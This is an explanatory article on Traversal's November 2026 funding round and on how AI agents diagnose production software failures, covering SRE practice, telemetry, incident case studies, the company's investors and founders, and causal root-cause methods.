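# Traversal's $120 million funding round and AI agents for software reliability

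## What does site reliability engineering involve?

On 3 November 2026, Traversal, a New York company whose AI agents look for the causes of failures in running software, announced a $120 million Series B round at a valuation of $1 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Traversal raises $120M at $1B valuation for its AI reliability agents*. A Series B is usually a start-up's second large sale of shares to venture capital firms, made when it has customers and wants money to expand. The valuation is what the whole company would cost at the share price in that sale. Investors often compare it with annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscription contracts now in force. For example, a customer on a contract of $20,000 a month adds $240,000 to ARR.

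Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping software services available and restoring them when they fail. The name comes from Google, where an engineer took charge of a seven-person production team in 2003. In Google's *Introduction* to the subject, that engineer defines SRE as what happens "when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". System administrators had often done this work by hand, and Google wanted people who would write software to do it. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, its SRE teams may spend at most half their time on operations, and they spend the rest on engineering projects such as automation. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) explains the methods to outsiders, and a rewritten edition appeared in October 2026.

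In site reliability engineering, "production" means the live systems that customers use, as opposed to test systems, and an "incident" is a failure or slowdown in production that needs a response. How quickly engineers must respond depends on what the company has promised. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for about 13 minutes in a quarter, so an engineer who takes half an hour to respond to an outage has already missed the target. Typical response times at Google are 5 minutes for services that users interact with directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones.

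### What running software records about itself

Engineers can rarely see a fault directly. They work from telemetry, the records that software produces about itself as it runs. Suppose that the checkout of an online shop has begun to fail:

- A log is a written record of individual events. Example: "14:02:07, payment service, no reply from card processor after 30 seconds."
- A metric is a number that software measures at regular intervals. Example: failed checkouts per minute rose from 3 at 14:00 to 410 at 14:05.
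- A trace follows one request through every service that handles it. Example: one customer's checkout took 0.04 seconds in the web server, 0.1 seconds in the stock check and 30 seconds in the payment service.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* says metrics are a good place to start when diagnosing a problem, because a graph can show when it began. Traces then help locate the problem, and logs may show its cause. Engineers also want a history of software releases and configuration changes, since a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it.

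The volume of data makes it difficult to find the cause of a failure. In a talk recorded in AI Engineer's *Finding the cause of a production incident in a sea of telemetry* (2025), Traversal's chief executive, Anish Agarwal, said a large production system can have petabytes of data and perhaps a trillion logs. Someone has to search them for the line that explains the failure, which may well be there.

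### From alert to verified repair

Most incidents start when a metric crosses a limit and monitoring software sends an alert to the phone of the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond. The engineer first does triage, which means judging how many users the problem affects and how badly.

The engineer then mitigates the problem, stopping the harm before anyone knows the cause. This might mean diverting traffic to healthy machines, switching off a failing feature or rolling back the latest release. New engineers find mitigating before diagnosing unsettling, and Google compares it with the rule that a pilot in an emergency must fly the airplane before troubleshooting.

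Diagnosis, or root cause analysis (RCA), is the search for the fault or change that started the incident. Engineers list possible causes and test them, either by comparing each with the telemetry or by changing something in a controlled way and watching the result. Often they can identify only a probable cause, because several factors may have caused the failure together and engineers don't want to break a live system again to confirm a theory.

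Engineers then repair that cause, verify that the service has recovered, and write a review called a postmortem. If they mitigate an incident without repairing its cause, the same fault can recur. In 2017 a bug made Google Home speakers request certain files about 50 times more often than they should have, which pushed them over a usage limit. According to Google's *Incident Response*, mitigation stopped the errors three times, but the team could prevent a recurrence only once it knew the root cause.

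One engineer can handle a small incident alone. For a large one, Google uses a command structure that firefighters devised in 1968 for wildfires. An incident commander coordinates and delegates, an operations lead directs the technical work, and a communications lead keeps managers and customers informed. Only the operations team should change the system, because uncoordinated fixes can make things worse. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends this structure if a second team has to help, customers can see the outage, or the problem is still unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis.

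A failure in Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs customers' software on groups of machines called clusters, shows how the stages work in practice. At 6:41 one morning an automatic test failed to create new clusters and paged the on-call engineer in London. She confirmed that real users were affected and declared an incident at 7:06. A support engineer posted a public notice at 7:24. The logs contained an error about security certificates, but the network, the available capacity and the signing process each seemed to work when the engineers checked them separately. A developer joined, then specialists in networking and computing. By 9:10 a dozen people were working on the incident and had found neither a cause nor a mitigation.

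At 9:56 they had a plausible explanation, which was that the certificate program could not start because its software image, the packaged copy that the machines download, was corrupt. The team blamed an outside library of images and started rebuilding the program's configuration to avoid that library, which would take about an hour. They had nearly finished when they found another reference to the same library and had to start again. Then at 11:29 an engineer noticed that the machines were already downloading from Google's own mirror, which held the bad copy. The team that ran the mirror deleted it at 11:59, and errors in Europe reached zero by 12:11. On-call engineers from six teams had joined the response, and 41 people had appeared in the chat channel.

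The responders spent nearly five of the five and a half hours between the first page and recovery finding the right cause. A diagnostic agent should shorten that kind of delay. But Google concluded in its own review that the responders would have ended the outage by about 10:00, without fully understanding it, if they had rolled every image back to a known good version at 9:56. They had no tool ready to do this.

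### Why one fault sets off many alarms

A large website is a collection of smaller services that call one another. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Traversal raises 120 million for AI site reliability engineering* (2026) gives the example of an online payment, which may depend on identity checks, stock records, databases and an outside payment processor. When one of these slows down, the service that called it has to wait. Waiting requests use up memory and connections until that service cannot answer its own callers either. Customers then see an error on the web page, which may be several services away from the original fault.

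Failures also spread through overload. Google describes an imaginary company with five datacenters. When three fail, the other two receive more traffic than they can handle and fail too.

Each team usually monitors its own service, so a fault in a shared system can set off a separate alert for each team. In October 2017, the internal time servers at PagerDuty, which makes software for paging engineers, began to drift. The SRE team got an alert at 7:53 p.m. A software team got one about clock errors in its services at 8:20, and another team got one at 9:17. The later alerts were accurate, but neither team's software was at fault. PagerDuty eventually called in every on-call engineer whose service relied on the time servers. An engineer changed the servers' configuration at 5:33 the next morning, and the incident commander spent another 40 minutes checking with the engineer for each service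 before closing the incident. It lasted more than ten hours but had very little effect on customers.

Whether a problem is a cause or a symptom depends on which team is looking at it. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* points out that slow database reads are a symptom to the database team and a cause to the website team. The order of the alerts doesn't reliably identify the cause either, since a team with sensitive alert limits may hear of a problem before the team that owns the fault. A dependency graph, which maps how services rely on each other, narrows the search if it is up to date. Google's engineers reported only limited success with alert rules built on complicated dependencies, and few teams maintained such rules because the infrastructure kept changing.

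*Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on safety engineering that starts from major outages in which no single component fails. Searching for one faulty service during such an outage would find nothing.

### Measuring the time to repair

Teams usually measure incident response by mean time to resolution (MTTR), the average time from the start of an incident to its repair. In some sources the R stands for "recovery". MTTR covers detection, triage, mitigation, diagnosis, repair and verification. It excludes the postmortem and much of the labor. Google estimates that an average incident takes six hours of work in total, including follow-up.

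Companies differ in when they consider an incident to have started and ended. Google counts the Kubernetes failure as 6 hours and 40 minutes long, but only five and a half hours passed between the alert and the recovery, so cluster creation had apparently been failing for over an hour before anyone knew. A company that starts counting at the alert would report the shorter figure. Google's recent work uses mean time to mitigate (MTTM), which measures the time until the harm stops, even if the underlying fault remains.

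An average can also hide how much incidents vary. Nine incidents of 20 minutes and one of ten hours give an MTTR of 78 minutes, which is far from the length of any of them. A tool that speeds up diagnosis can save only the time that diagnosis takes. If diagnosis takes up half of an hour-long incident, cutting diagnosis time by 90% saves 27 minutes, or 45% of the total.

### Dashboards, statistics and agents

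Observability tools such as Datadog, Grafana and Splunk collect telemetry and let engineers search and chart it. They can show that checkouts are failing and for how long. Traditionally, the engineer decides which chart to open next. Agarwal calls this "dashboard dumpster diving" and describes incident channels that grow to as many as a hundred people. He has a product to sell, but the 41 people in Google's chat channel suggest that he isn't greatly exaggerating.

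AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) refers to older products that apply statistics and conventional machine learning to the same data. A typical product learns the normal range of a metric, flags departures from it and groups alerts that occur together. But unusual behavior may be harmless, and when two things go wrong at the same time, one may not have caused the other. Agarwal complains that engineers end up with thousands of alerts, of which perhaps one is useful.

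Google's engineers partly agree. In *AI in SRE*, a 2026 white paper on the company's current practice, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that monitoring software can easily mistake a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic for a failure. Google still uses statistical methods, although its 2016 book advised against "magic" systems that learn their own limits or detect causes automatically. A shorter 2026 post by Malesevic and Heiser, also titled *AI in SRE*, describes automatic anomaly detection for cloud products whose customers differ too much for one fixed limit. Google also builds it into dashboards that assemble the evidence for a particular incident, and credits those dashboards with cutting MTTM by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. The older methods therefore seem to help when something else supplies the context, a milder verdict than Agarwal's.

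A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can explain what a log entry means, but on its own it needs someone to find the entry first. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps with software tools. In the checkout example, it might read the alert, request traces, see that the payment service is slow, look up that service's recent changes and read the code of the latest one, using each result to choose the next step. The industry calls agents that do part of this work AI SRE. The research firm Gartner published its first market guide to such tools in January 2026, according to *What is AI SRE?*, a guide from Rootly, a company that helped popularize the term.

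Agents also have to be fast. Agarwal warns that an agent making one simple query at a time could search for days, while an answer is really useful only within two to five minutes. Google's alert agents have about two minutes to query many sources in parallel and attach their findings to the alert, with links to the evidence. They cannot change anything in production. A related Google system gives the engineer one likely cause and ways to check it, and in a controlled comparison this advice alone cut MTTM by 10%.

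Another Google agent, AI Operator, handles more of the incident response. It investigates the alert, tests possible causes and selects a mitigation, which a human must approve if the operation is critical. It then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. If it cannot identify the cause, it hands the incident to an engineer with a record of everything it has tried.

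## What did Traversal announce, and who is behind it?

Three Californian venture capital firms, Kleiner Perkins, Redpoint Ventures and Khosla Ventures, co-led Traversal's Series B. Lead investors negotiate the price and usually buy the largest part of a round. Sequoia Capital, Battery Ventures and Amex Ventures, the venture capital arm of American Express, also took part, according to AlleyWatch (2026), which tracks New York start-up funding daily. The investors received 12% of the company for their $120 million if the $1 billion valuation includes the new money, as headline valuations usually do, or about 10.7% if it doesn't.

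Dina reports that Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia, both earlier investors, increased their stakes. TrustList's *Traversal raises $120m Series B for its AI site reliability engineer*, which closely follows the company's own announcement, says instead that they put in more money. The two claims differ because new shares dilute existing shareholders, so an investor could have put in more money and still own a smaller part of the company than before. A firm with 10% of Traversal, for example, would have had to buy about $12 million of the new shares to keep its 10%.

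Mullick (2026), in *Traversal raises $120 million at $1 billion valuation*, calls Battery an existing investor too. But the company's funding announcements of June 2025 and March 2026 don't mention Battery, and in May 2026 Traversal named only Kleiner Perkins, Sequoia and Amex Ventures as backers. So Battery was either new or had invested earlier without being named. Redpoint and Khosla also seem to be new, and two of the three leads apparently had no old shares. This makes the price more credible, because a higher valuation makes an existing investor's old shares look more valuable, while a new investor only pays more.

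Traversal is still the only source for the amount and the valuation. TrustList's editors marked the round "not yet independently verified", which is normal for a private company that doesn't have to publish its accounts.

### How the funding adds up to $173 million

Dina and AlleyWatch both put Traversal's total funding at $173 million. It came in three announcements:

| Announced | Investment | Amount | Investors |
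|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Seed round and Series A | $48 million | Sequoia (led the seed round), Kleiner Perkins (led the Series A), NFDG, Hanabi |
| March 2026 | Strategic investment | About $5 million | Amex Ventures |
| November 2026 | Series B | $120 million | Kleiner Perkins, Redpoint and Khosla (co-leads), Sequoia, Battery, Amex Ventures |

A seed round is a start-up's first substantial sale of shares, often before it has much of a product, and a Series A normally comes next. *Traversal emerges from stealth with $48 million from Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins* (Garfinkle, 2025) and the founders' own *Announcing our Seed and Series A from Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins* each give a single figure for the two rounds, and nobody has published the split. NFDG is the fund of investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Mike Volpi and Bryan Offutt lead Hanabi. AlleyWatch lists neither fund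 among the Series B investors.

"Stealth" means working without publicity. Sequoia Capital says its partnership with Traversal began in 2024, so the company had Sequoia's backing for months before saying so publicly.

The March 2026 amount is the least certain of the three. Traversal announced the Amex Ventures investment without disclosing its size. The $5 million figure comes from a company profile by the conference organizer AI Engineer. The profile puts total funding at roughly $53 million, so it apparently predates the Series B. If so, the $5 million can't have been calculated from the later total of $173 million. The figure is probably right, because $48 million, $5 million and $120 million add up to exactly that total.

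### Investors with other ties to the company

American Express became a customer at the same time as its venture arm invested in Traversal. The partnership was only beginning when Matthew Liste, who runs infrastructure at American Express, said in the joint announcement that the company looked forward to seeing how Traversal could speed up root cause analysis. By May, Traversal listed American Express among the companies that had deployed its product.

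The March investment is less than 3% of everything Traversal has raised, so the contract probably matters more than the money. American Express is letting a start-up's agents examine its production systems, which is a sign of confidence from a large financial company. But it also owns shares in Traversal, which gives it a reason to speak well of the product.

On 27 May 2026, Traversal announced that Redpoint had put it on the InfraRed 100, a list of promising private cloud infrastructure companies that the firm has drawn up every year since 2023. Redpoint co-led Traversal's Series B just over five months later. The list shows that Redpoint was already interested in the spring. Since the award and the investment both came from Redpoint, they are not two separate endorsements.

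The same applies to some of the other honors the company displays. Three of the nine items under "Awards & Recognition" on Traversal's *About Us* page come from Redpoint or Sequoia. One of the two testimonials there is from Shay Banon, a founder of the software company Elastic, who praises how Traversal uses Elastic's search product. Redpoint has also invested in Nubank, the Brazilian online bank, which Dina says is a Traversal customer. These ties are common among start-ups, where investors often introduce the companies they fund to one another, but they mean that fewer independent people have vouched for Traversal than the list of names suggests.

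The investors have given two main reasons for backing the company. Bogomil Balkansky, a partner at Sequoia, told Garfinkle that every new kind of technology needs monitoring and security, so those two fields produce big winners from time to time. His examples in monitoring included Splunk, Datadog and New Relic. Mamoon Hamid of Kleiner Perkins argued that the growth of AI-written code leaves engineers with more software to troubleshoot. He made that case in June 2025 and again when his firm co-led the Series B.

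Both men also point to a large existing market, and the cost of outages is part of the pitch. Kleiner Perkins' *Traversal* page puts the cost of downtime at up to $1.9 million an hour. The founders wrote in June 2025 that it was up to $1 million an hour during major incidents. Both figures describe worst cases, and the wide gap between the company's figure and its lead investor's suggests that neither shows much more than that outages can be expensive.

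### What the money is for

Mullick reports that Traversal will use the money to expand its platform and automate more troubleshooting work. The company calls its goal "self-driving production", meaning systems that detect, diagnose and eventually fix incidents with less human work. Neither Mullick nor TrustList breaks down the planned spending by research, sales and hiring.

A good part of the money will presumably pay for staff. Traversal had 35 employees in July 2025, according to Columbia Engineering's *From Theorist to Tech CEO* (2025). By March 2026 it had more than 90 and had just hired six senior managers in a month, for engineering and for sales and marketing. Several of its new engineering leaders came from Splunk, AppDynamics and other companies that sell observability tools.

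In the title of its funding post, listed on its *Newsroom* page, Traversal promises to "Close the Outer Loop of the SDLC with a Superintelligent AI SRE". SDLC stands for software development life cycle. Programmers call writing and testing code on their own machines the "inner loop", and the "outer loop" is what follows, when a company releases the code, runs it and learns from its failures. Closing the loop would mean passing those lessons back to the people or programs that write the next version. "Superintelligent" usually describes AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Here the word is best read as advertising, because the product that Dina, Mullick and TrustList describe looks for faults in software and suggests repairs.

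Traversal has described automatic repair inconsistently. In June 2025 the founders wrote that their agent already "autonomously troubleshoots, remediates, and even prevents" the most complex incidents. In the same post they offered customers read-only access, which would let an agent look at a system but not change it. In March 2026 Traversal said that its product could "even auto-remediate", and its website now lists "Self-healing" as a capability. Yet in November TrustList described fixing incidents as something the company's systems would do eventually. Perhaps the agents can already make some repairs for customers who allow it, and the company wants to extend the range. In June 2025, at least, the founders seem to have described more than customers were using the product to do.

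### The products launched with the round

Traversal announced new products alongside the funding. TrustList mentions two items:

- **Traversal Workers** became generally available, which means that any customer can buy them as a finished product. Workers are agents that start investigating as soon as an alert fires, without waiting for an engineer to ask.
- **A set of launches for platform teams**, the groups inside large companies that run shared tools for all the other engineers. The company's own headline counts seven launches and promises to put these teams "in Control".

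In an earlier release, Traversal had already made Incident Workers generally available and put Alert Workers into public beta, a trial stage open to all customers. Incident Workers join the chat channel where engineers are handling a failure and run their own investigation, while Alert Workers sort through alerts and reduce noise. The same release introduced a web console for managing a fleet of these agents. In November, Traversal may therefore have mainly moved Alert Workers from beta to finished product.

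Dina also describes Traversal MCP, which passes what the system has learned about production to AI coding agents so that they can avoid causing the next incident. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Of the products in the reports, Traversal MCP comes closest to the outer loop in the headline. The company's website now lists another post above the funding announcement, whose title begins "Traversal Closes the Outer Loop of the SDLC", although closing that loop is what the funding was for.

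### Four founders and a cold email

Traversal began when Ahmed Lone, a master's student at Columbia University, emailed Anish Agarwal, an assistant professor there whom he didn't know, to ask about his research. They got on well, and two more researchers joined them, Raaz Dwivedi of Cornell Tech and Raj Agrawal, whom Agarwal had met while both were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The four met after class at 10 p.m. each weeknight, and sometimes talked over Zoom until 2 a.m. about whether to give up what they were doing and start a company. Agarwal had the most obvious reason to hesitate, because he had begun a tenure-track job at Columbia that semester. He told Garfinkle that he had watched other researchers build companies and felt he "had to get in the game".

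Traversal's founders first called the company Interaction Labs, according to Sequoia Capital. The current name refers partly to graph traversal, in which a computer program explores a network by following links from one point to the next, much as an engineer traces a failure from service to service.

Garfinkle, Mullick and AlleyWatch say Traversal was founded in 2023, but Sequoia, its first major investor, says 2024. A July 2025 Columbia Engineering article puts Lone's email about eighteen months earlier, around January 2024, which fits Sequoia's date better. The founders may have been talking in late 2023 and formed the company the next year, though "eighteen months" would then be slightly too short. Either way, Traversal reached a $1 billion valuation within about three years.

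Three of the founders come from academic research, and two of them specialize in causal machine learning, a set of methods for determining whether one event caused another or merely coincided with it.

Agarwal, the chief executive, has a doctorate in computer science from MIT and has worked for Amazon, Microsoft Research and Boston Consulting Group. Traversal is his first start-up. He told Columbia Engineering that finding root causes was arguably the hardest research problem he had taken on. The company's website calls him a professor of operations research and computer science, but his title at Columbia is assistant professor.

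Dwivedi earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, held research posts at Harvard and MIT, and is now on the faculty of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. Besides causal methods, he works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. He has also worked at Microsoft Research and at WorldQuant, an investment firm that trades using mathematical models.

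Lone is the only one of the four whose official biography mentions being on call. He studied computer science and finance at the University of Pennsylvania and became a high-frequency trader at Citadel Securities, where software buys and sells in fractions of a second and a fault can cost money immediately. In a Sequoia recording, he describes an incident he had to troubleshoot minutes before the market opened. According to his biography, pages at three in the morning caused "more than a few failed dates", and he wants to end on-call work for good.

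Agrawal, who also has a doctorate in computer science from MIT, studied how networks of genes cause disease. Genes switch one another on and off, so one faulty gene can disturb many healthy ones, and a biologist has to work out which gene caused the problem. Agrawal thought the same reasoning could apply to services in a large software system.

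## How do Traversal's agents look for the cause of a failure?

Traversal's agents work in two phases, which Agrawal described in June 2025 in Sequoia Capital's *From DevOps ‘Heart Attacks’ to AI-Powered Diagnostics With Traversal’s AI Agents*. Before anything fails, the software reads the customer's code and telemetry and builds a map of what depends on what. This takes five to ten hours, or up to a day for a large customer. When an incident starts, the agents use the map and live data to choose where to look.

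The founders arrived at this design after an earlier one failed. At small companies, they had reviewed the last hundred incidents, worked out how engineers usually investigated them, and built those steps into the agent. When they tried it on a past incident at a company with thousands of services, its accuracy was zero, and no change to the instructions helped. They then removed everything specific to one company and let the models do far more computation during each investigation.

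An investigation now makes thousands of network calls. ZenML's *AI-Powered Incident Response and Site Reliability Engineering at Scale* (2024), a summary of a talk by Traversal, says investigations can reach five million tokens, more than twice the length of the Harry Potter series. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. The talk is apparently more recent than the 2024 label suggests.

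Traversal mostly relies on other companies' language models. Its customers tend to have a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic already, and Agarwal said that bringing in a different model would mean about a year of security reviews. Competitors can use the same models, so any advantage Traversal has must come mainly from how it prepares the data and what tools it gives the models.

### Collecting and compressing the telemetry

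Traversal reads what the customer's existing tools have recorded, including observability tools such as Datadog and Splunk, code stores such as GitHub, and places where staff write things down, such as Slack and Jira. The company calls this Agentless Data Capture, where "agent" means a small monitoring program that many products install on every machine, not an AI agent. According to Traversal's *AI Info*, a page written for chatbots, the access is read-only and raw telemetry never leaves the customer's environment. This makes the product easier to install and to trust, but Traversal can't use information that the customer's tools failed to record.

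Next, the software compresses the data. Traversal's *Introducing Causal Indexer™* gives the example of a payment service that writes 50,000 log lines an hour, of which 49,950 are routine confirmations. The indexer replaces the routine lines with a pattern, a count and a usual rate. It keeps the other 50 in full and records what changed, by how much, and which upstream service changed first. Traversal says this can shrink telemetry by a factor of up to 1,000. Some of its other pages call the compression step the AI-Native Compressor, so Causal Indexer may be a newer name for the same thing.

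This kind of compression is much better than random sampling. An engineer who kept one line in every 1,000 at random would have only about a 5% chance of keeping any of the 50 unusual lines.

But Traversal goes further and says the indexer retains all the information in the 50,000 lines. Elsewhere it promises "zero critical signal loss". The first claim can't be literally true, because nobody can rebuild 49,950 separate lines from a pattern, a count and a rate. Suppose a bug charges 40 customers twice. Each confirmation looks routine, and the total barely changes. An engineer would notice the fault only by finding two confirmations with the same order number, and a count doesn't include order numbers. According to ZenML, the agents can also send live queries to tools such as Datadog, so they might still find the duplicates in the original logs, but the compressed data wouldn't give them a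 reason to look.

Antimetal, which also builds AI for production systems, is more open about this trade-off. In *Compressing Production Telemetry for Agents*, Roy (2026) reports fitting 10 to 100 times more telemetry into the same space and titles one section "Lossy by Design".

### Four layers of the Production World Model

The compressed data goes into what Traversal calls the Production World Model, a machine-readable description of the customer's whole production environment. Traversal's *Introducing Production World Model™* lists four layers:

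- **Behavioral baselines** record what is normal for each component at each time of day. A payment service that takes 200 milliseconds to respond may be normal at 2 p.m. and unusual at 2 a.m.
- **Dependency relationships** form the dependency graph. Example: checkout reads from the orders database.
- **Change context** covers software releases, configuration changes and changes to infrastructure. Example: someone edited the database's settings at 14:00.
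- **Tribal knowledge** is what experienced staff know and telemetry doesn't show. Example: the orders database matters more than the one for product reviews.

To build the dependency graph, Traversal uses language models to match names and fields in logs that refer to the same thing. It also uses statistical methods to look for components whose measurements rise and fall together in ways that suggest one affects the other. Agrawal said self-play, in which a program improves by practicing against itself, helps the agents learn which paths through the graph to try first. He didn't explain what the practice consists of.

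Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. A trace of a customer's request proves that checkout called the database, while the code shows only that it could. Two measurements may move together because a third component is driving both, in which case a graph built on that evidence would contain a false connection. Traversal's launch post doesn't explain how the software weighs one kind of evidence against another.

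According to Traversal, the model rebuilds itself continuously and is most accurate when it matters most, such as after a recent change or when a new service misbehaves for the first time. The dependency graph may well be up to date then, but the baselines can't be, because a ten-minute-old service has no record of its normal behavior at, say, 2 a.m. A baseline that keeps adapting can also hide a slow fault, such as a program using slightly more memory every day for a month, because each day looks much like the one before.

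Traversal lists staff knowledge as the fourth layer of its model, but ZenML reports that the company stores it separately, in a component called the Knowledge Bank, so that mistaken beliefs can't corrupt what the software has learned from data. Traversal may be using "model" more broadly in one place than in the other. Storing staff knowledge separately seems safer, since engineers' notes go out of date too.

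### A slow database at 14:02

Agarwal's own example of a hard case is a bank that gathered thousands of engineers when customers couldn't log in. The culprit, as Dina retells it from Forbes, turned out to be one slow database buried in the bank's software. Agarwal said that the bank had a similar failure some months afterward and that Traversal's agents needed only five minutes to trace it. A smaller, invented version shows what the agents have to work out:

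- **14:00:** An engineer changes the settings of an online shop's orders database and cuts the memory it can use to hold recently read data.
- **14:02:** The database becomes slow.
- **14:03:** Checkout, which reads from the database, starts to fail.
- **14:03:** On other machines, a job that writes sales reports suddenly uses far more processing power.
- **14:04:** The order history page, which also reads from the database, starts to fail.

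The slow database broke both checkout and the order history page, and neither affects the other. Checkout perhaps failed sooner because it gets more traffic. Software that groups events by time would put all five events together. It might also wrongly suggest that checkout broke the order history page, because checkout failed first and the two often fail together.

Statisticians distinguish between observing an event and causing it. Let X mean "checkout is failing" and Y mean "order history is failing". P(Y|X) is the probability that order history is failing when someone observes that checkout is failing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y|do(X)) for the probability that order history would fail if someone broke checkout on purpose.

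The two can be very different. Suppose the database is slow 2% of the time. While it is slow, each service independently has a 90% chance of failing, and at other times each has a 1% chance. Each service then fails 2.8% of the time overall. P(Y|X) is 59%, since most checkout failures happen while the database is slow. But breaking checkout on purpose does nothing to the database, so order history would fail no more often than usual:

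P(Y|do(X)) = (0.90 × 0.02) + (0.01 × 0.98) = 0.028, or 2.8%

An engineer who looked only at the 59% would spend the outage repairing checkout while the order history page stayed broken.

Traversal's agents have read-only access, so they can't break checkout to see what happens. They have to estimate the effect of an intervention from records, as the formula does. The formula works only if someone has measured the database. Otherwise, the agents can't separate the two cases, and checkout still appears to be the cause.

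Sometimes ordinary operations provide something close to an experiment. Elastic, which sells search and observability tools, describes an incident in which errors began in the same minute that a new software release went out. Some requests were still going to the old release, which failed on 28.2% of them. The new release failed on 27.2% of its requests, so it wasn't the cause. Elastic says its agent worked this out in 72 seconds.

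### Three tests for a possible cause

The Causal Search Engine is Traversal's name for the part that investigates. Traversal's *Causal Search Engine™* describes three checks on each possible cause. The engine looks at whether the candidate is upstream of the symptom in the dependency graph, whether its behavior changed before the symptom appeared, and whether there is a plausible mechanism that fits the evidence. Here is how the checks would apply to the online shop:

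| Candidate | Position | Timing | Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings change, 14:00 | Upstream of the database and both services | Before every symptom | With less memory, the database reads from disk, which is slower | Survives |
| Slow database, 14:02 | Upstream of both services | Before both failures | Services wait for replies and give up | Survives, as a middle step |
| Checkout, 14:03 | Order history doesn't call it | Before order history failed | None | Rejected |
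| Report job, 14:03 | Doesn't use the database | After the database slowed | None | Rejected |
| Order history, 14:04 | Checkout doesn't call it | After checkout failed | None | Rejected |

Checkout passes the timing test but fails the position test. The settings change and the slow database pass every test because they belong to the same causal chain. The engine has to determine that the settings change caused the database to slow down, then keep tracing back until it finds no earlier cause.

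The mechanism test is the hardest to automate and probably the most useful. If the settings change is to blame, the database should have begun reading more from disk soon after 14:00, before its replies slowed down. If disk reads stayed flat, the change did not cause the slowdown, even though it came first and was in the right place. A language model helps because it can identify what the new setting does. But language models can generate a plausible mechanism for almost anything, so the engine has to check each one against the telemetry.

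Traversal has named the methods its agents use but explained little about how they work. *Introducing Causal Search Engine™* mentions causal machine learning, causal structure discovery and counterfactual inference, which are all real fields of research. It doesn't give an algorithm, specify which statistical tests the engine runs, or explain what happens when a language model's judgment conflicts with the statistics. AI Engineer's notes on Agarwal's 2025 talk likewise describe the parallel search as a stated approach, not "a disclosed algorithm".

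The company also says the engine can follow a chain of causes for 20 steps or more across services. The chance of a mistake grows with the length of the chain. If the engine got each step right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, it would get a 10-step chain entirely right 60% of the time and a 20-step chain 36% of the time.

A post on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's site (CNCF, 2026) treats RCA as fundamentally a correlation problem rather than a causal one. In that design, software gathers signals from several sources and suggests where the fault lies, and engineers check the suggestion. This would probably be enough for the online shop, where an engineer who saw the slow database near the top of a list would soon look up its recent changes. Causal methods should matter more when the cause is many steps away, in a system run by a team that nobody has called.

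### Ten thousand tests and a hundred false leads

Traversal says the engine runs roughly 10,000 analytical tests in the time a standard approach takes to run 100. It argues, reasonably, that an investigator who checks only the first fifty explanations will unknowingly miss a cause that is five hundredth on the list.

The 10,000 figure is imprecise. Traversal says an older approach gets through "a few hundred" in the same time, and *AI Info* calls the 10,000 "investigations" instead of tests. These descriptions don't identify the rival system Traversal used for the comparison or how much data the two systems had to search.

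Running more tests also produces more false leads. Suppose each of 10,000 tests has a 1% chance of flagging something harmless. The engine would then flag about 100 harmless things, with the real cause somewhere among them. It needs filters, and the checks on position and timing can serve as two. If each lets through 10% of the false leads, and the two are independent, only one is left:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1

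An engineer could easily deal with one real cause and one false lead. But the filters are rarely independent in a cascading failure, because the failure spreads along the same connections that the dependency graph records. The services nearest the slow database in the graph also fail soonest after it. False leads that pass the position filter are therefore likely to pass the timing filter too. If 60% of them do, six survive instead of one.

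The assumed 1% is also optimistic during a large outage. Most such tests check whether a measurement has departed from its baseline. Few have on a quiet day, but hundreds do in a cascade, and the tests correctly flag them all even though nearly all are symptoms rather than causes.

Stricter tests would help only up to a point. To keep the chance of any false lead at 1%, each of the 10,000 tests would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million. Tests that strict would miss faint early signs, such as the first small rise in disk reads at 14:01.

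The filters can also discard the real cause. If the position, timing and mechanism filters each wrongly reject it 5% of the time, and those errors are independent, the engine discards the real cause in about one incident in seven. Traversal publishes an overall accuracy figure, but its posts about the engine don't include error rates for the separate filters.

### Published methods and the founders' research

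Researchers have published causal methods for RCA whose steps anyone can check. Two from 2022 show the main ideas. CIRCA, by Mingjie Li and colleagues, treats a fault as an unplanned intervention. It predicts each measurement from the ones upstream of it and flags those where the prediction fails. In the online shop, CIRCA would flag the database because customer traffic doesn't account for its slowness. It wouldn't flag checkout, because the slow database fully accounts for the errors there.

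In *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, Kailash Budhathoki and colleagues ask how unusual the outcome would have been if one component had behaved normally. If the database had run at its usual speed, most of the checkout errors would not have happened, so the method assigns the database most of the blame. When several components contribute, the method divides the blame using Shapley values, a game theory formula for sharing credit among team members.

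Both methods depend on having the right causal graph. They also work on numbers, so they can point to the database but can't read its settings file and explain what went wrong. Later researchers have tried to fill these gaps. Some learn the graph from the order in which alerts fire and the delays between them. Others have a language model examine the evidence around one service at a time and label that service as a cause or a symptom, while a conventional program decides where to look next and records the labels. Traversal's product, as far as the company has described it, is closest to the second approach.

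*A Goal-Driven Survey on Root Cause Analysis* (2025) reviews research from 2014 to 2025 on cloud incidents and sorts it by goal. Researchers use "root cause analysis" for several tasks, which makes their claims hard to compare. If a settings change makes a database fail, for example, a method that names only the database has succeeded by one definition, but by another it still has to find the settings change.

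The founders' research is relevant, though it doesn't show how well the product works. *Synthetic Interventions*, a paper by Agarwal, Devavrat Shah and Dennis Shen that first appeared in 2020, estimates what would have happened to a person or thing under a treatment it never received by combining the records of similar cases that did receive it. In the online shop, the same idea might be used to estimate how fast the orders database would have been at 14:02 under its old settings, based on a weighted mix of similar databases that nobody had changed.

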